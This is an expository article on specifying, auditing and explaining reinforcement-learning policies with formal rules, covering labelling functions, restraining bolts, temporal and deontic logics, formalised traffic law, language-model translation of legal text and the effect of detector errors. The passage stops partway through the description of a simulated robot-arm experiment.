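# Specifying, auditing and explaining learned policies in the language of formal rules

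## What the agent knows and what the rulebook says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it settles on the actions that bring the most reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robot control, driving and medical treatment planning. Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. The observations are usually things like positions, pixels and sensor readings.

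The people responsible for such a system describe its behaviour in different terms. An owner wants no alcohol to reach minors; a safety officer wants the machine to stay out of a forbidden area. Knowledge representation, an older branch of artificial intelligence, turns sentences like these into explicit facts and rules that a program can reason with. For example, from the fact "she left the shop without paying" and the rule "leaving without paying counts as stealing", a program can conclude that she stole. Learning produces behaviour that works in situations nobody wrote down beforehand, including those where an action can have more than one outcome.

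Reasoning from explicit rules and learning by trial and error have complementary strengths. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) observes that rule-based reasoning often struggles in large, uncertain and continuous environments, while learning gives no guarantee of what exactly the system has learned. This is why there is interest in combining a trained policy with a rulebook, a set of rules in a formal language by which people can judge the policy.

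### How an agent learns a policy

The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible outcome of an action, and a reward for each step. Alcaraz gives a small example with three states and two actions. If the agent takes action a₁ in state S₁, it has a 95% chance of staying there and a 5% chance of moving to S₂. If it takes a₀ in S₁ and arrives in S₀, it earns a reward of 5. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

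A more useful example is the office gridworld, a small test environment that *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses throughout. The agent has four actions (up, down, left and right) and moves through a building in which some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office, or decorations that break when the agent steps on them. In the version with 12 by 9 cells, the state is the agent's position, so there are 108 states.

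A policy for this world assigns an action to every cell ("in cell (4,5), go down") or, more generally, a probability to each action in every cell. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much each one counts. A reward that comes k steps after the next one is multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with the agent's fourth action is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the outset. At γ = 0 only the next reward would matter, and at γ = 1 a late reward would count as much as an early one. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

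Q-learning is a classic way of finding it. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a: its current estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, which has brought a reward r and a new state s′, it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. Suppose the only task is to reach the office in cell (4,4), which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. All entries start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the agent steps down from (4,5) into the office, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. On the next run, the agent gets no reward for stepping down from (4,6) to (4,5), but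 the best move from (4,5) is already worth 0.5, so the entry for the earlier move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over repeated runs, moves further from the office gain value in the same way, until the agent only has to pick the action with the highest entry in each cell.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the method converges on optimal behaviour in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Learning agents therefore mix some random moves into their choices. A table is impractical for large problems, so a neural network estimates the numbers instead, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

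Even a table small enough to print does not help the safety officer much. The table for the office world has 108 × 4 = 432 numbers, which rank the moves in each cell by expected reward. It has no labels for coffee, offices or decorations.

### Atoms, labels and traces

An atom is a basic statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "at the coffee machine". The office world has eight atoms: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places A, B, C and D. In its simplest form, a labelling function takes a state and returns a label, which is the set of atoms that are true in that state. Eight atoms give 2⁸ = 256 conceivable labels, but the agent can only stand in one place at a time, and most cells have the empty label.

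The state alone often doesn't determine whether an atom is true. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) uses a mining task in which one atom becomes true when the agent digs at a gold square, but not when it only stands there. Many definitions therefore have the labelling function take the state before, the action, and the state after as inputs.

As the agent moves, the labels line up into a trace, the sequence of sets of true atoms that one run produces. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a run through five positions in which the agent has to visit the coffee machine and then the office:

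| Moment | Move just made | Agent's state | True atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | (4,6) | none |
| 2 | left | (3,6) | coffee |
| 3 | right | (4,6) | none |
| 4 | down | (4,5) | none |
| 5 | down | (4,4) | office |

The third column shows the information available to the agent, and the last column shows the trace: {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. Anyone can check the rule "coffee first, then the office" against the trace without a floor plan. The same check would work in a building with a different layout if someone supplied a labelling function for it.

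In this run, unlike in the simpler task of reaching the office, the reward depends on the agent's history. The agent is in the same cell at moments 1 and 3, and the label is empty both times, but in between it has been to the coffee machine. It earns 1 if it walks into the office from moment 3, but would have earned nothing if it had walked there straight from moment 1. Its position is therefore not enough to choose well, and Q-learning on positions alone runs into trouble. Rules about conduct very often depend on history too. To apply "Do not serve the same guest twice", somebody or something has to keep track of which guests have been served.

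If there is no atom for decorations, a run that smashes a vase and a run that avoids it can have identical traces, and no rule written in the available atoms can tell them apart. Parac and colleagues therefore require the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the run has ended. They also drop the usual assumption that the labelling function is always right. Real detectors are noisy, and when the labelling function makes a mistake, called a grounding error, the rulebook is applied to facts that do not hold.

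### Two sets of features of one world

In the office world, the agent's state determines which atoms are true, because each cell has a fixed label. This may not hold elsewhere, because the people who write rules tend to care about things that the engineers had no reason to let the agent sense.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) starts from this mismatch. Its example is a service robot at a party. The robot's inputs are its own position, the places where it can pick up drinks and snacks, and the places where people sit. It can move, grasp things and hand them over, and it receives a reward for each delivery. From this reward alone, it learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. But the host wants it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. Checking whether it does so requires each guest's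 identity and age and a record of what each has received. The robot senses neither identity nor age, and it has no memory of whom it has served.

Suppose the world passes through a sequence of states w₁, …, wₙ. A feature is a function that takes a world state and returns a value, such as a coordinate or true/false. Some features make up the agent's state s, and others determine which atoms are true. For simplicity, the paper assumes that these two sets of features are entirely separate. The same history of the world yields both the agent states s₁, …, sₙ, on which the robot's original reward depends, and the labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, on which the host's rule depends. Neither party has to know how the two sequences are related.

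Suppose the robot stands at the same table with the same glass of wine on two evenings. On the first, the guest is forty and has had nothing to drink; on the second, the guest is fifteen. The robot's state is identical on both evenings, so a policy that reads only this state must treat the two guests alike, however long training lasts.

De Giacomo and colleagues work around part of the problem with a restraining bolt, an added module that watches the atoms and gives the agent extra rewards and a signal of how far the rule has been met. The signal can replace the missing memory of who has been served, but it doesn't include anyone's age. In their experiment the two guests sat at known, fixed positions, which presumably made the rule on alcohol learnable because the agent could rely on where the minor sat instead of the minor's age. This would fail if the guests swapped seats unnoticed. De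 Giacomo and colleagues express the general point as "You can't teach pigs to fly" and promise only that the agent will conform as far as it can.

Keeping the two descriptions apart still has advantages. In the video game Breakout, another of their examples, the agent's state holds the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball. Under the rule, the bricks must disappear column by column from left to right, and checking this requires a record of every brick. The same rule worked for an agent that could only move its paddle and for one that could also shoot. An authority can thus write a rule without knowing how the machine works inside, and an engineer can build a simpler machine without sensors needed only to check the rule.

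### Specifying, auditing and explaining

People want a shared description for different purposes, which place different requirements on it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) groups satisfying constraints, verifying models and giving interpretations under a single category, safety and interpretability. The party robot example shows why it is useful to separate them.

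Specifying comes before training. The host states what the robot should do on all future evenings, and the training has to turn that statement into behaviour. This does not require a theory of how the robot's sensor readings relate to the guests' ages. The world, or a simulator of it, only has to produce both sets of features at every step, so that the rewards arrive at the right moments. Classical knowledge representation would have required an explicit link between the two vocabularies, and De Giacomo and colleagues see learning without one as a main attraction of their approach.

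Auditing checks, after training, whether the finished policy keeps the rule. This check is needed because an agent trained on a rule may still break it; De Giacomo and colleagues say plainly that they do not guarantee strict compliance even after training. To check formally that the policy satisfies the rule, they write, one must first supply the missing link, a model of how the robot's actions affect the features in the host's rule. Only then can one apply model checking, an exhaustive search through the runs that the model allows. An easier method is to record a number of evenings and test each trace against the rule. This takes no model, but it covers only the recorded evenings, and it requires a log of ages and deliveries because the robot's own log of positions is not enough.

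An explanation concerns a single decision. Suppose a guest asks why the robot went past her with the wine. In the robot's terms, the answer is that moving on had a higher estimated value than stopping, which is correct but useless to her. In the host's terms, the answer is that she is fifteen, wine is alcoholic and the rule forbids serving alcohol to minors. Giving the host's answer requires the atoms that were true at that moment and the rule that applied to them. It also requires some reason to think the rule affected the choice, which an audit does not need. A robot that has learned never to pick up wine would pass every audit of the rule on alcohol. If it brought a fifteen-year-old lemonade, "because you are a minor" would cite a true fact and a rule in force, but it would be the wrong explanation, because the robot would have brought a forty-year-old lemonade too.

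## Writing a rule in a formal language

The host's rule on alcohol is an English sentence, so someone has to write it in a language with a fixed meaning before a program can train on it, test a trace against it or cite it in an explanation. Temporal logics, which express statements about sequences, handle order and deadlines well. Deontic logics, which express obligation and permission, are better at handling exceptions and what should happen after someone breaks a rule.

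### Duties over time

De Giacomo and colleagues wrote rules for their restraining bolts in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. A formula of LTLf is true or false of a trace. It consists of atoms, the usual connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and operators that look ahead from the present moment of the run:

| Operator | Name | True at a moment if |
|---|---|---|
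| ○φ | next | there is a next moment, and φ is true then |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later moment |
| □φ | always | φ is true now and at every later moment |
| φ R ψ | release | ψ stays true up to and including the moment when φ first becomes true, or to the end of the run if φ never does |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other temporal operators. For example, ◇φ is short for "true U φ", and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ. The older logic LTL has the same operators but is defined over traces that never end. On a finite trace, "eventually" means before the trace ends. The last moment has no next one, so ○φ is false there whatever φ is.

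Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use a game in which a merchant crosses a map from its home to a market and collects wood and ore on the way. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas. The labels contain atoms for where the merchant is, for whether the sun is down, and also for the action it takes, because many rules forbid an action whatever comes of it. The patterns they use for three kinds of duty look like this when applied to the game:

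| Kind of duty | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at each moment | Never take wood from a tree | □(at_tree → ¬extract) |
| Maintain until a deadline | After sundown, stay out of dangerous areas until you reach the market | □(sundown → (at_market R ¬at_danger)) |
| Achieve before a deadline | From home, reach the market before sundown | □(at_home → (at_market R ¬sundown)) |

Suppose the merchant produces the trace {at_home}, {at_tree, extract}, {at_danger}, {sundown}, {sundown, at_market}. The merchant breaks the ban on taking wood at the second moment. It complies with the duty to avoid danger after sundown, because it visits the dangerous area before then. It misses its deadline, because the sun is down at the fourth moment and the merchant reaches the market only at the fifth.

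The formulas also settle borderline cases, perhaps not as their author intended. With the release operator, a merchant that arrives at the moment of sundown is late. If the run stops after the third moment, the deadline formula is true even though the merchant never reached the market, because the sun never set. An author who wants the merchant to arrive even if the sun never sets has to add ◇at_market.

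A program can convert any LTLf formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one label at a time and tracks how far the agent has met or broken the rule.

### Why "ought" is not a temporal formula

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. Unlike other constraints, a norm remains in force when an agent breaks it. The formulas above don't capture this. If the merchant takes wood, □(at_tree → ¬extract) is false of its run, but the ban is still in force, which is why the merchant has done something wrong. The formula is also true of a run in which the merchant is never at a tree, so its truth doesn't show whether the ban ever applied.

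Neufeld and colleagues state that no LTLf formula faithfully expresses obligation. They treat LTLf formulas as compliance specifications, which are true exactly when the agent has complied. Guido Governatori, whom they cite, made this point in the title of a 2015 paper, *Thou Shalt Is Not You Will*.

The difference has practical consequences when a rulebook provides for its own violation. In one version of the game, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must give up its goods by unloading them. A single formula for both duties would be:

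□¬at_danger ∧ □((at_danger ∧ attack) → unload)

Any run that satisfies the left half also satisfies the right half, since the merchant is never in danger. The formula is therefore equivalent to □¬at_danger, and the duty to give up the goods has no effect. If the only road to market leads through a dangerous area, the merchant violates the formula whether it surrenders its goods or fights. Neufeld and colleagues restore the difference between these two runs by giving each duty its own formula and its own penalty in training, but the difference then comes from the penalties rather than the logic.

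### Chisholm's puzzle

Deontic logic gives obligation its own operator. In Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known system, Oφ means "it is obligatory that φ". "Forbidden", Fφ, is short for O¬φ, and "permitted", Pφ, is short for ¬O¬φ. Oφ is true in a possible world if φ holds in all the worlds that are ideal relative to it. A person can therefore be obliged to do something in a world where they don't do it, which is the combination that LTLf could not express.

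Two principles of the system are important here. If O(φ → ψ) and Oφ are true, so is Oψ, and Oφ rules out O¬φ. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how they go wrong, with four sentences:

- A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The obvious translation is O go, O(go → tell), ¬go → O¬tell, and ¬go. The first two formulas imply that he ought to tell them, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The system doesn't allow both obligations to hold, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

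Changing the translation doesn't help, because it removes the contradiction only by making one of the four sentences redundant. If the duty to tell is written as go → O tell, it follows from ¬go, and if the duty not to tell is instead written as O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from O go.

The trouble comes from the duty not to tell, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it applies because the man has broken another duty. The ideal worlds don't show what he should do if he doesn't go, because he goes in all of them. Many later systems therefore use conditional obligations, written O(A|B) for "A is obligatory if B", which can't be defined by combining O with an ordinary "if".

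Exceptions cause a separate problem. Since Pφ only denies O¬φ, adding a permission to a rulebook that contains the ban produces another contradiction, not an exception. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss an example with both difficulties. A cottage must not have a fence; if it has one, the fence must be white; a cottage by the sea may have a fence. For seaside cottages, the permission cancels both the ban and the duty to have a white fence. Painting a fence white does not cancel the ban, so the owner of a white fence inland has still broken it. Hatschka and colleagues warn against encoding the colour rule as "there may be a fence if it is white", because this would lose part of the original ban.

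### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic is a rule language designed for legal reasoning. "Defeasible" means that a stronger argument can override a conclusion. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses it to govern a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The cube may not enter the centre cell, number 4, unless a sign is green. If it is there illegally, it must leave.

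A rulebook in this logic contains facts, rules and a list of priorities between rules. Strict rules, written with →, admit no exceptions. Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, hold unless a stronger rule applies, and a subscript O or P marks their conclusion as an obligation or a permission. The compensation operator ⊗ joins a duty to its repair: in b₁ ⊗ b₂, the duty is b₁, and if the facts show that b₁ has failed, b₂ becomes obligatory as well. With simplified names, the rules for the centre cell are:

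```
r1:  cube        ⇒O  ¬in_cell4 ⊗ exit_cell4
r2:  green_sign  ⇒P  in_cell4
r2 > r1
```

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning to an argument. To establish a conclusion, the program needs a rule whose conditions are met. For every rule with the opposite conclusion, it must then show either that the rule doesn't apply or that a stronger rule defeats it. With only a cube on the grid, r1 applies and nothing opposes it, so the cube must stay out of cell 4. If the cube is in the cell anyway, the ban remains in force and exit_cell4 also becomes obligatory. If the sign is green, r2 applies and defeats r1, so the ban no longer holds. The duty to leave doesn't hold either, because there is no violation to repair.

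Without the last line, r1 and r2 would block each other, because defeasible logic draws neither conclusion from a conflict that no priority settles.

Chisholm's example is easy to handle in this language. The rules are "⇒O go", "go ⇒O tell" and "¬go ⇒O ¬tell", with the fact ¬go. The second rule does not apply because it requires the fact that he goes, and an obligation to go does not establish that fact. The other two rules imply that he ought to go and that, given that he does not go, he ought not to tell them.

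### Deontic answer set programming

Answer set programming is a general method for solving problems stated as rules. A solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing without support. A program can have one answer set, several or none. The rulebook for the centre cell can use ordinary predicates for the deontic notions:

```
permitted(in_cell4)   :- green_sign.
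forbidden(in_cell4)   :- cube, not permitted(in_cell4).
obligatory(exit_cell4) :- forbidden(in_cell4), in_cell4.
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The exception is in the words "not permitted(in_cell4)", and the repair duty is in the last line, which requires both a ban and a cube that is in breach of it. The two encodings agree in every situation:

| Facts besides the cube | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| none | It must stay out of cell 4 |
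| in_cell4 | The ban is in force, the cube is in breach, and it must leave |
| green_sign | It may enter |
| green_sign, in_cell4 | It may be there and need not leave |

In these programs, "not" means that the solver has no grounds for a statement. A separate negation, written with a minus sign, requires grounds for the opposite. If a camera fails to detect the sign, "not green_sign" is true but "-green_sign" is not. Whoever writes the rules has to decide which negation an exception should depend on, because the choice determines what the agent may do when it lacks information.

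For more complicated conflicts, Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints. An answer set that leaves out a duty gets a penalty with a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the penalties at the highest level first. In one of their examples, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child is at level 3 and the promise at level 2, so in the only answer set she helps the child. Weights within a level let several small duties together match a large one, which a simple priority between two rules can't express.

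Special solvers add deontic operators to the language. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) uses one of them, deolingo, to guide a simulated taxi. The program evaluates one moment at a time and has no operator for "eventually", so the rulebook obliges the taxi to be at the destination whenever a passenger is on board. The taxi violates this duty as soon as it picks someone up, and a contrary-to-duty obligation to drive towards the destination then applies for the whole trip. In LTLf, "reach the destination" would be an ordinary duty to achieve something, but contrary-to-duty obligations and exceptions would be harder to express.

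### Legal words and plainer ones

The taxi also has a duty to be at a safe place in an emergency. Neither "emergency" nor "safe place" is something it senses directly. Constitutive norms supply the connection. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which goes back to the philosopher John Searle, and they define the terms that obligations, prohibitions and permissions use. Neufeld and van Berkel give the taxi three of them:

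- A hurricane counts as an emergency.
- Being at the shelter counts as being at a safe place.
- Being at home counts as being at a safe place, if there is no risk of flooding.

Suppose the labelling function outputs the brute facts that there is a hurricane and that the taxi is at home. The constitutive norms turn these into the institutional facts that there is an emergency and, if there is no threat of flooding, that the taxi is safe. The duty applies only after this step. If the city decides that a wildfire is also an emergency, it adds one line, and every rule about emergencies then covers wildfires.

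Constitutive norms can form long chains, but each chain has to end in atoms that the labelling function can evaluate as true or false. For example, "driving without due care" may count as an offence, but someone still has to define "without due care" in terms of such atoms.

### Formalising road traffic law

These languages can also express some road traffic laws, which were written for people rather than machines. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) formalised nine rules for German motorways, four general and five specific to motorways. They collected the relevant provisions from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They then restated each rule in precise natural language so that lawyers could check it, defined the predicates it needed, and combined them into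 formulas.

They chose metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. Their safe-distance rule, for example, gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. LTL cannot directly state a duration, although in a model with fixed time steps one can count steps instead. *SanDRA* (2025), which presents a system in which a language model proposes driving decisions, notes that conversion tools can translate traffic rules from metric temporal logic into LTLf. The system checks the decisions against formal rules because rules in the model's prompt may lead to ambiguous interpretations.

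Vague words required the most decisions. Maierhofer and colleagues had to define "congestion", "abruptly" and "slightly higher speed" numerically. In their evaluation, a vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less, and "slightly higher" means less than 20 km/h faster. The safe distance depends on assumed braking powers and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For two cars travelling at 108 km/h, their formula gives a safe distance of about 11 metres, which would rise to 32 metres with a reaction time of one second.

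When the rules were tested on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, about 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and only 37% obeyed all eight rules evaluated together. Some of the perfect scores mean little because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, reversed or had to form an emergency lane. The recordings alone can't show whether the low overall figure is due to human driving or the chosen thresholds. But the safe distance was only 11 metres at motorway speed, so an overly strict formula is unlikely to explain the tailgating.

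Rules for junctions were harder to formalise. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cover five: stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority by signs, and left turns. They leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles, congestion and police officers' signals, and they assume an unobstructed view. Their stop rule requires a vehicle to stand still in front of the stop line for three seconds. About 90% of vehicles at two real junctions complied. Many of the others rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just past it.

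Researchers have also encoded traffic rules in formal languages other than temporal logic. Bhuiyan and colleagues, in *Traffic Rules Compliance Checking of Automated Vehicle Maneuvers* (2024), encoded rules from Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic, which can represent exceptions directly. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) used Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into logic, for Rules 170 to 183 of the British Highway Code, which cover junctions. Some of these rules contain the word "MUST" and are backed by statute, so breaking them is an offence. Most of the others describe what a good driver does, and a rulebook that turns both kinds into plain obligations loses the difference. Rule 171 tells drivers to wait for "a safe gap", a phrase that people can apply without a definition but an autonomous agent may not be able to.

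The formalised part of traffic law is therefore still small, a few dozen rules in these projects. The main obstacles are vague wording and situations with many kinds of road user.

### Having language models translate the rules

Formalising law by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder codes four to five pages a day. Several groups have therefore tried using large language models to do the work.

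In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules from German court decisions about solid white lines on roads into Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules. People then checked whether each translation ran and was faithful to the original.

| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four-stage instructions, no worked examples | 15 of 20 | 25% |
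| Original wording, 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Regularised English, 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |

The four-stage instructions had the model identify who does what under which conditions, describe the traffic scene, write the logic, and present the result with an explanation. Their advantage over the original wording with examples rests on only five rules, the ones that just one of the two methods got right. The staged instructions got four of these right and the original wording got one.

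Every method failed to translate three of the rules. The first forbids drivers to begin overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and the translations did not connect the ban to the narrow lane. The second states that crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate prohibition on overtaking. The third allows a pedestrian to trust that no vehicle will come from the left on the oncoming lane. Zin and colleagues don't explain the last two failures, but neither rule is an instruction, so they have no obvious place in a vocabulary of prohibited, permitted and obligatory actions.

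Some mistakes are hard to notice because the program still runs. One translation turned "or" into "and" in a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. Zin and colleagues also found that the model wrote predicates such as safe_distance without giving numbers to define them, and tended to translate "Stop until the light turns green" as a ban with no reference to time. The model often captured an "unless" within a rule correctly, but did not reliably state which of two conflicting rules has priority.

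The target language can also cause part of a rule to be lost, even if the model makes no mistakes. *SafeAuto* (2025) prompts a model to translate driving rules into first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and predicates, and to ignore permissions, meaning anything a driver "may" do. This keeps the output simple, but when a permission is an exception to a ban, omitting it makes the ban stricter than the law.

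Horner and colleagues had several models translate part of an Australian consumer protection code for telecommunications into defeasible deontic logic, and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on other sections of the code produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. So 20% of its rules had no match, and it missed 31% of the experts' rules. No other set-up did clearly better on either measure. The models always chose correctly between obligation, permission and prohibition. Their mistakes were in the conditions and the choice of atoms.

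These figures probably overstate the errors. Horner and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote valid rules that the experts had left out, or split one expert rule into several equivalent ones. The comparison counted these as wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also old models, and newer ones may do better.

A perfect score against one set of expert rules would show only that a model had matched one reading of the law, because experts can formalise the same text differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. Working independently, they agreed in meaning on about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. The experiment also suggests that people should agree on the atoms before a person or a model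 writes the rules.

### Choosing a language

How much computation a language requires depends on when the reasoning takes place. An LTLf formula must be converted into an automaton, which is computationally demanding but happens only once. Each step of the agent then requires a single look-up. A deontic reasoner has to work through the rulebook again whenever the facts change. Neufeld and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding to repeat at every training step, whereas Waldner and colleagues report that their legal reasoning ran efficiently while the robot was operating. The computational requirements below are worst cases for rulebooks without variables.

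| Language | Suits | Handles badly | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf | Order, deadlines, "never", "before" | Permissions, exceptions, repair duties | Checking a trace takes time proportional to formula length times trace length; the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the formula |
| Metric temporal logic | Durations, such as three seconds at a stop sign | The same as LTLf | Checking a recorded trace stays cheap; rewriting in LTLf makes formulas grow with the length of the intervals |
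| Standard Deontic Logic | Simple duties that never conflict | Exceptions, repair duties, time | Checking consistency is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Exceptions, priorities, repair duties | Deadlines, weighing many small duties against a large one | All conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rulebook, at every step |
| Deontic answer set programming | Definitions, exceptions, weighted conflicts | Deadlines, unless the author encodes time separately | Finding an answer set is NP-complete, and harder still if conclusions may contain "or"; the solver runs at every step |

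## Connecting the words of a rule to what the agent senses

All of these languages take their atoms as given. If a reasoner receives the fact in_cell4, it concludes that the cube must leave, even if the cube is somewhere else. The people who build the labelling function may therefore influence what a rulebook does as much as the people who write the rules.

### Ways to build a labelling function

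The simplest labelling function is a hand-written test. In the office world, one line of code can make the atom "office" true when the agent's coordinates are (4,4). Anyone can read and check such a test, and it makes no mistakes as long as the coordinates are right. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, note that nearly all work on deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on hand-written tests based on the simulator. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a recent method for training an agent on many temporal formulas, still assumes that labels are always correct and leaves uncertain ones to future work.

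A robot outside a simulator has camera images instead, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels mean "a pedestrian is crossing". The usual alternative is to train a classifier. Someone labels which atoms are true at each step of some recorded runs, and a neural network learns to predict these labels from the images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, collected 2,000 runs for this purpose in each of three test environments, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps per environment.

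Classifiers can handle raw sensor data, but their accuracy differs from atom to atom. Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers for the office world on 1,000 random runs and measured their F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected. A perfect classifier scores 1. The average score was 0.95 for the mail, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations. The rule against stepping on decorations therefore depended on the least reliable atom.

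Large models trained on images and text need no examples of the particular task. An engineer describes the atom in words and asks the model whether a picture shows it. In a small simulated driving world, Li and colleagues found GPT-4o nearly as effective as the classifiers they had trained. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, used Gemma-4-31B in the same way. Querying it at every training step would have been impractical, so they had it label a fixed set of recordings, then trained a small classifier on these labels for use with agents that learned by acting. Adding an atom to the rulebook then requires little more than writing a new question. But accuracy again varied greatly between atoms, and the method worked best for visually unambiguous conditions.

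A probe is a small model that reads information from inside a larger network. The network turns an image into a long list of numbers, and the probe learns to recover something specific from that list, such as an object's position. Probes are especially useful with a world model, a network that predicts how the list will change after a given action. The probe can then estimate where an object would end up, so a program can check the action against a rule before the robot takes it. However, the estimate contains the errors of both the prediction and the probe.

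Some researchers have tried to avoid labelling atoms at all. *Time to Reason* (2026) trains an image recogniser with only one label per sequence, "compliant" or "non-compliant". Training adjusts the recogniser when its output leads to the wrong verdict under the rule. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains the recogniser together with the policy, from raw observations and rewards, and reports performance comparable to that with the true labels. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) also learns the automaton for the task.

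These methods save work, but they suit a rulebook less well, because a verdict on a whole sequence doesn't always determine what each atom means. Under the rule "never touch a vase or a lamp", a recogniser that labels vases as lamps and lamps as vases still produces the right verdict every time. The mistake would only become apparent when someone added a rule about lamps alone.

### How small errors add up

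Suppose a detector for "in the forbidden area" gives a false alarm in 1% of the steps that the agent spends elsewhere. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 such steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Under a rule of the form "never", a single false alarm marks the whole run as a violation. To bring the chance below 5%, the detector could give at most about one false alarm in 3,900 such steps.

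Tasks that require several correct labels in a row have a similar problem. If each label has an 80% chance of being right, a sequence of three is entirely right about half the time, and a sequence of five only about a third of the time. Parac and colleagues trained agents to visit places in a fixed order using detectors of this quality. The agents did well with up to three places, worse with four, and much worse with five.

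How far to trust a single detection depends on how often the atom is true, as well as on the detector's accuracy. In an example by Parac and colleagues, a sensor detects the coffee machine 99% of the time when the agent is there, and wrongly detects it 1% of the time when the agent is elsewhere. Two of the building's 108 cells have a coffee machine. If the agent spends 10,800 steps evenly across the building, it is at a coffee machine for 200 of them, and the sensor detects it in 198. In the other 10,600 steps, there are 106 false alarms. So 198 of 304 detections, or 65%, are correct. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the same calculation gives 48%. The things that rules forbid are often rare too, especially once an agent has learned to avoid them.

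In practice, errors are often correlated. A reflection that causes a camera error at one spot will probably do so on every visit. The number of false alarms then depends more on the agent's route than on the length of the run, and looking again from the same spot doesn't help.

### A robot arm under legal rules

Waldner and colleagues measured how grounding errors affect their simulated robot arm, which follows rules in defeasible deontic logic. The arm pushes a 9 cm wide cube across a grid of 13.3 cm wide cells. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and has to reach the opposite one, so the direct route always leads through the forbidden centre. Each of the eight tasks has 50 variations, for 400 runs per agent.

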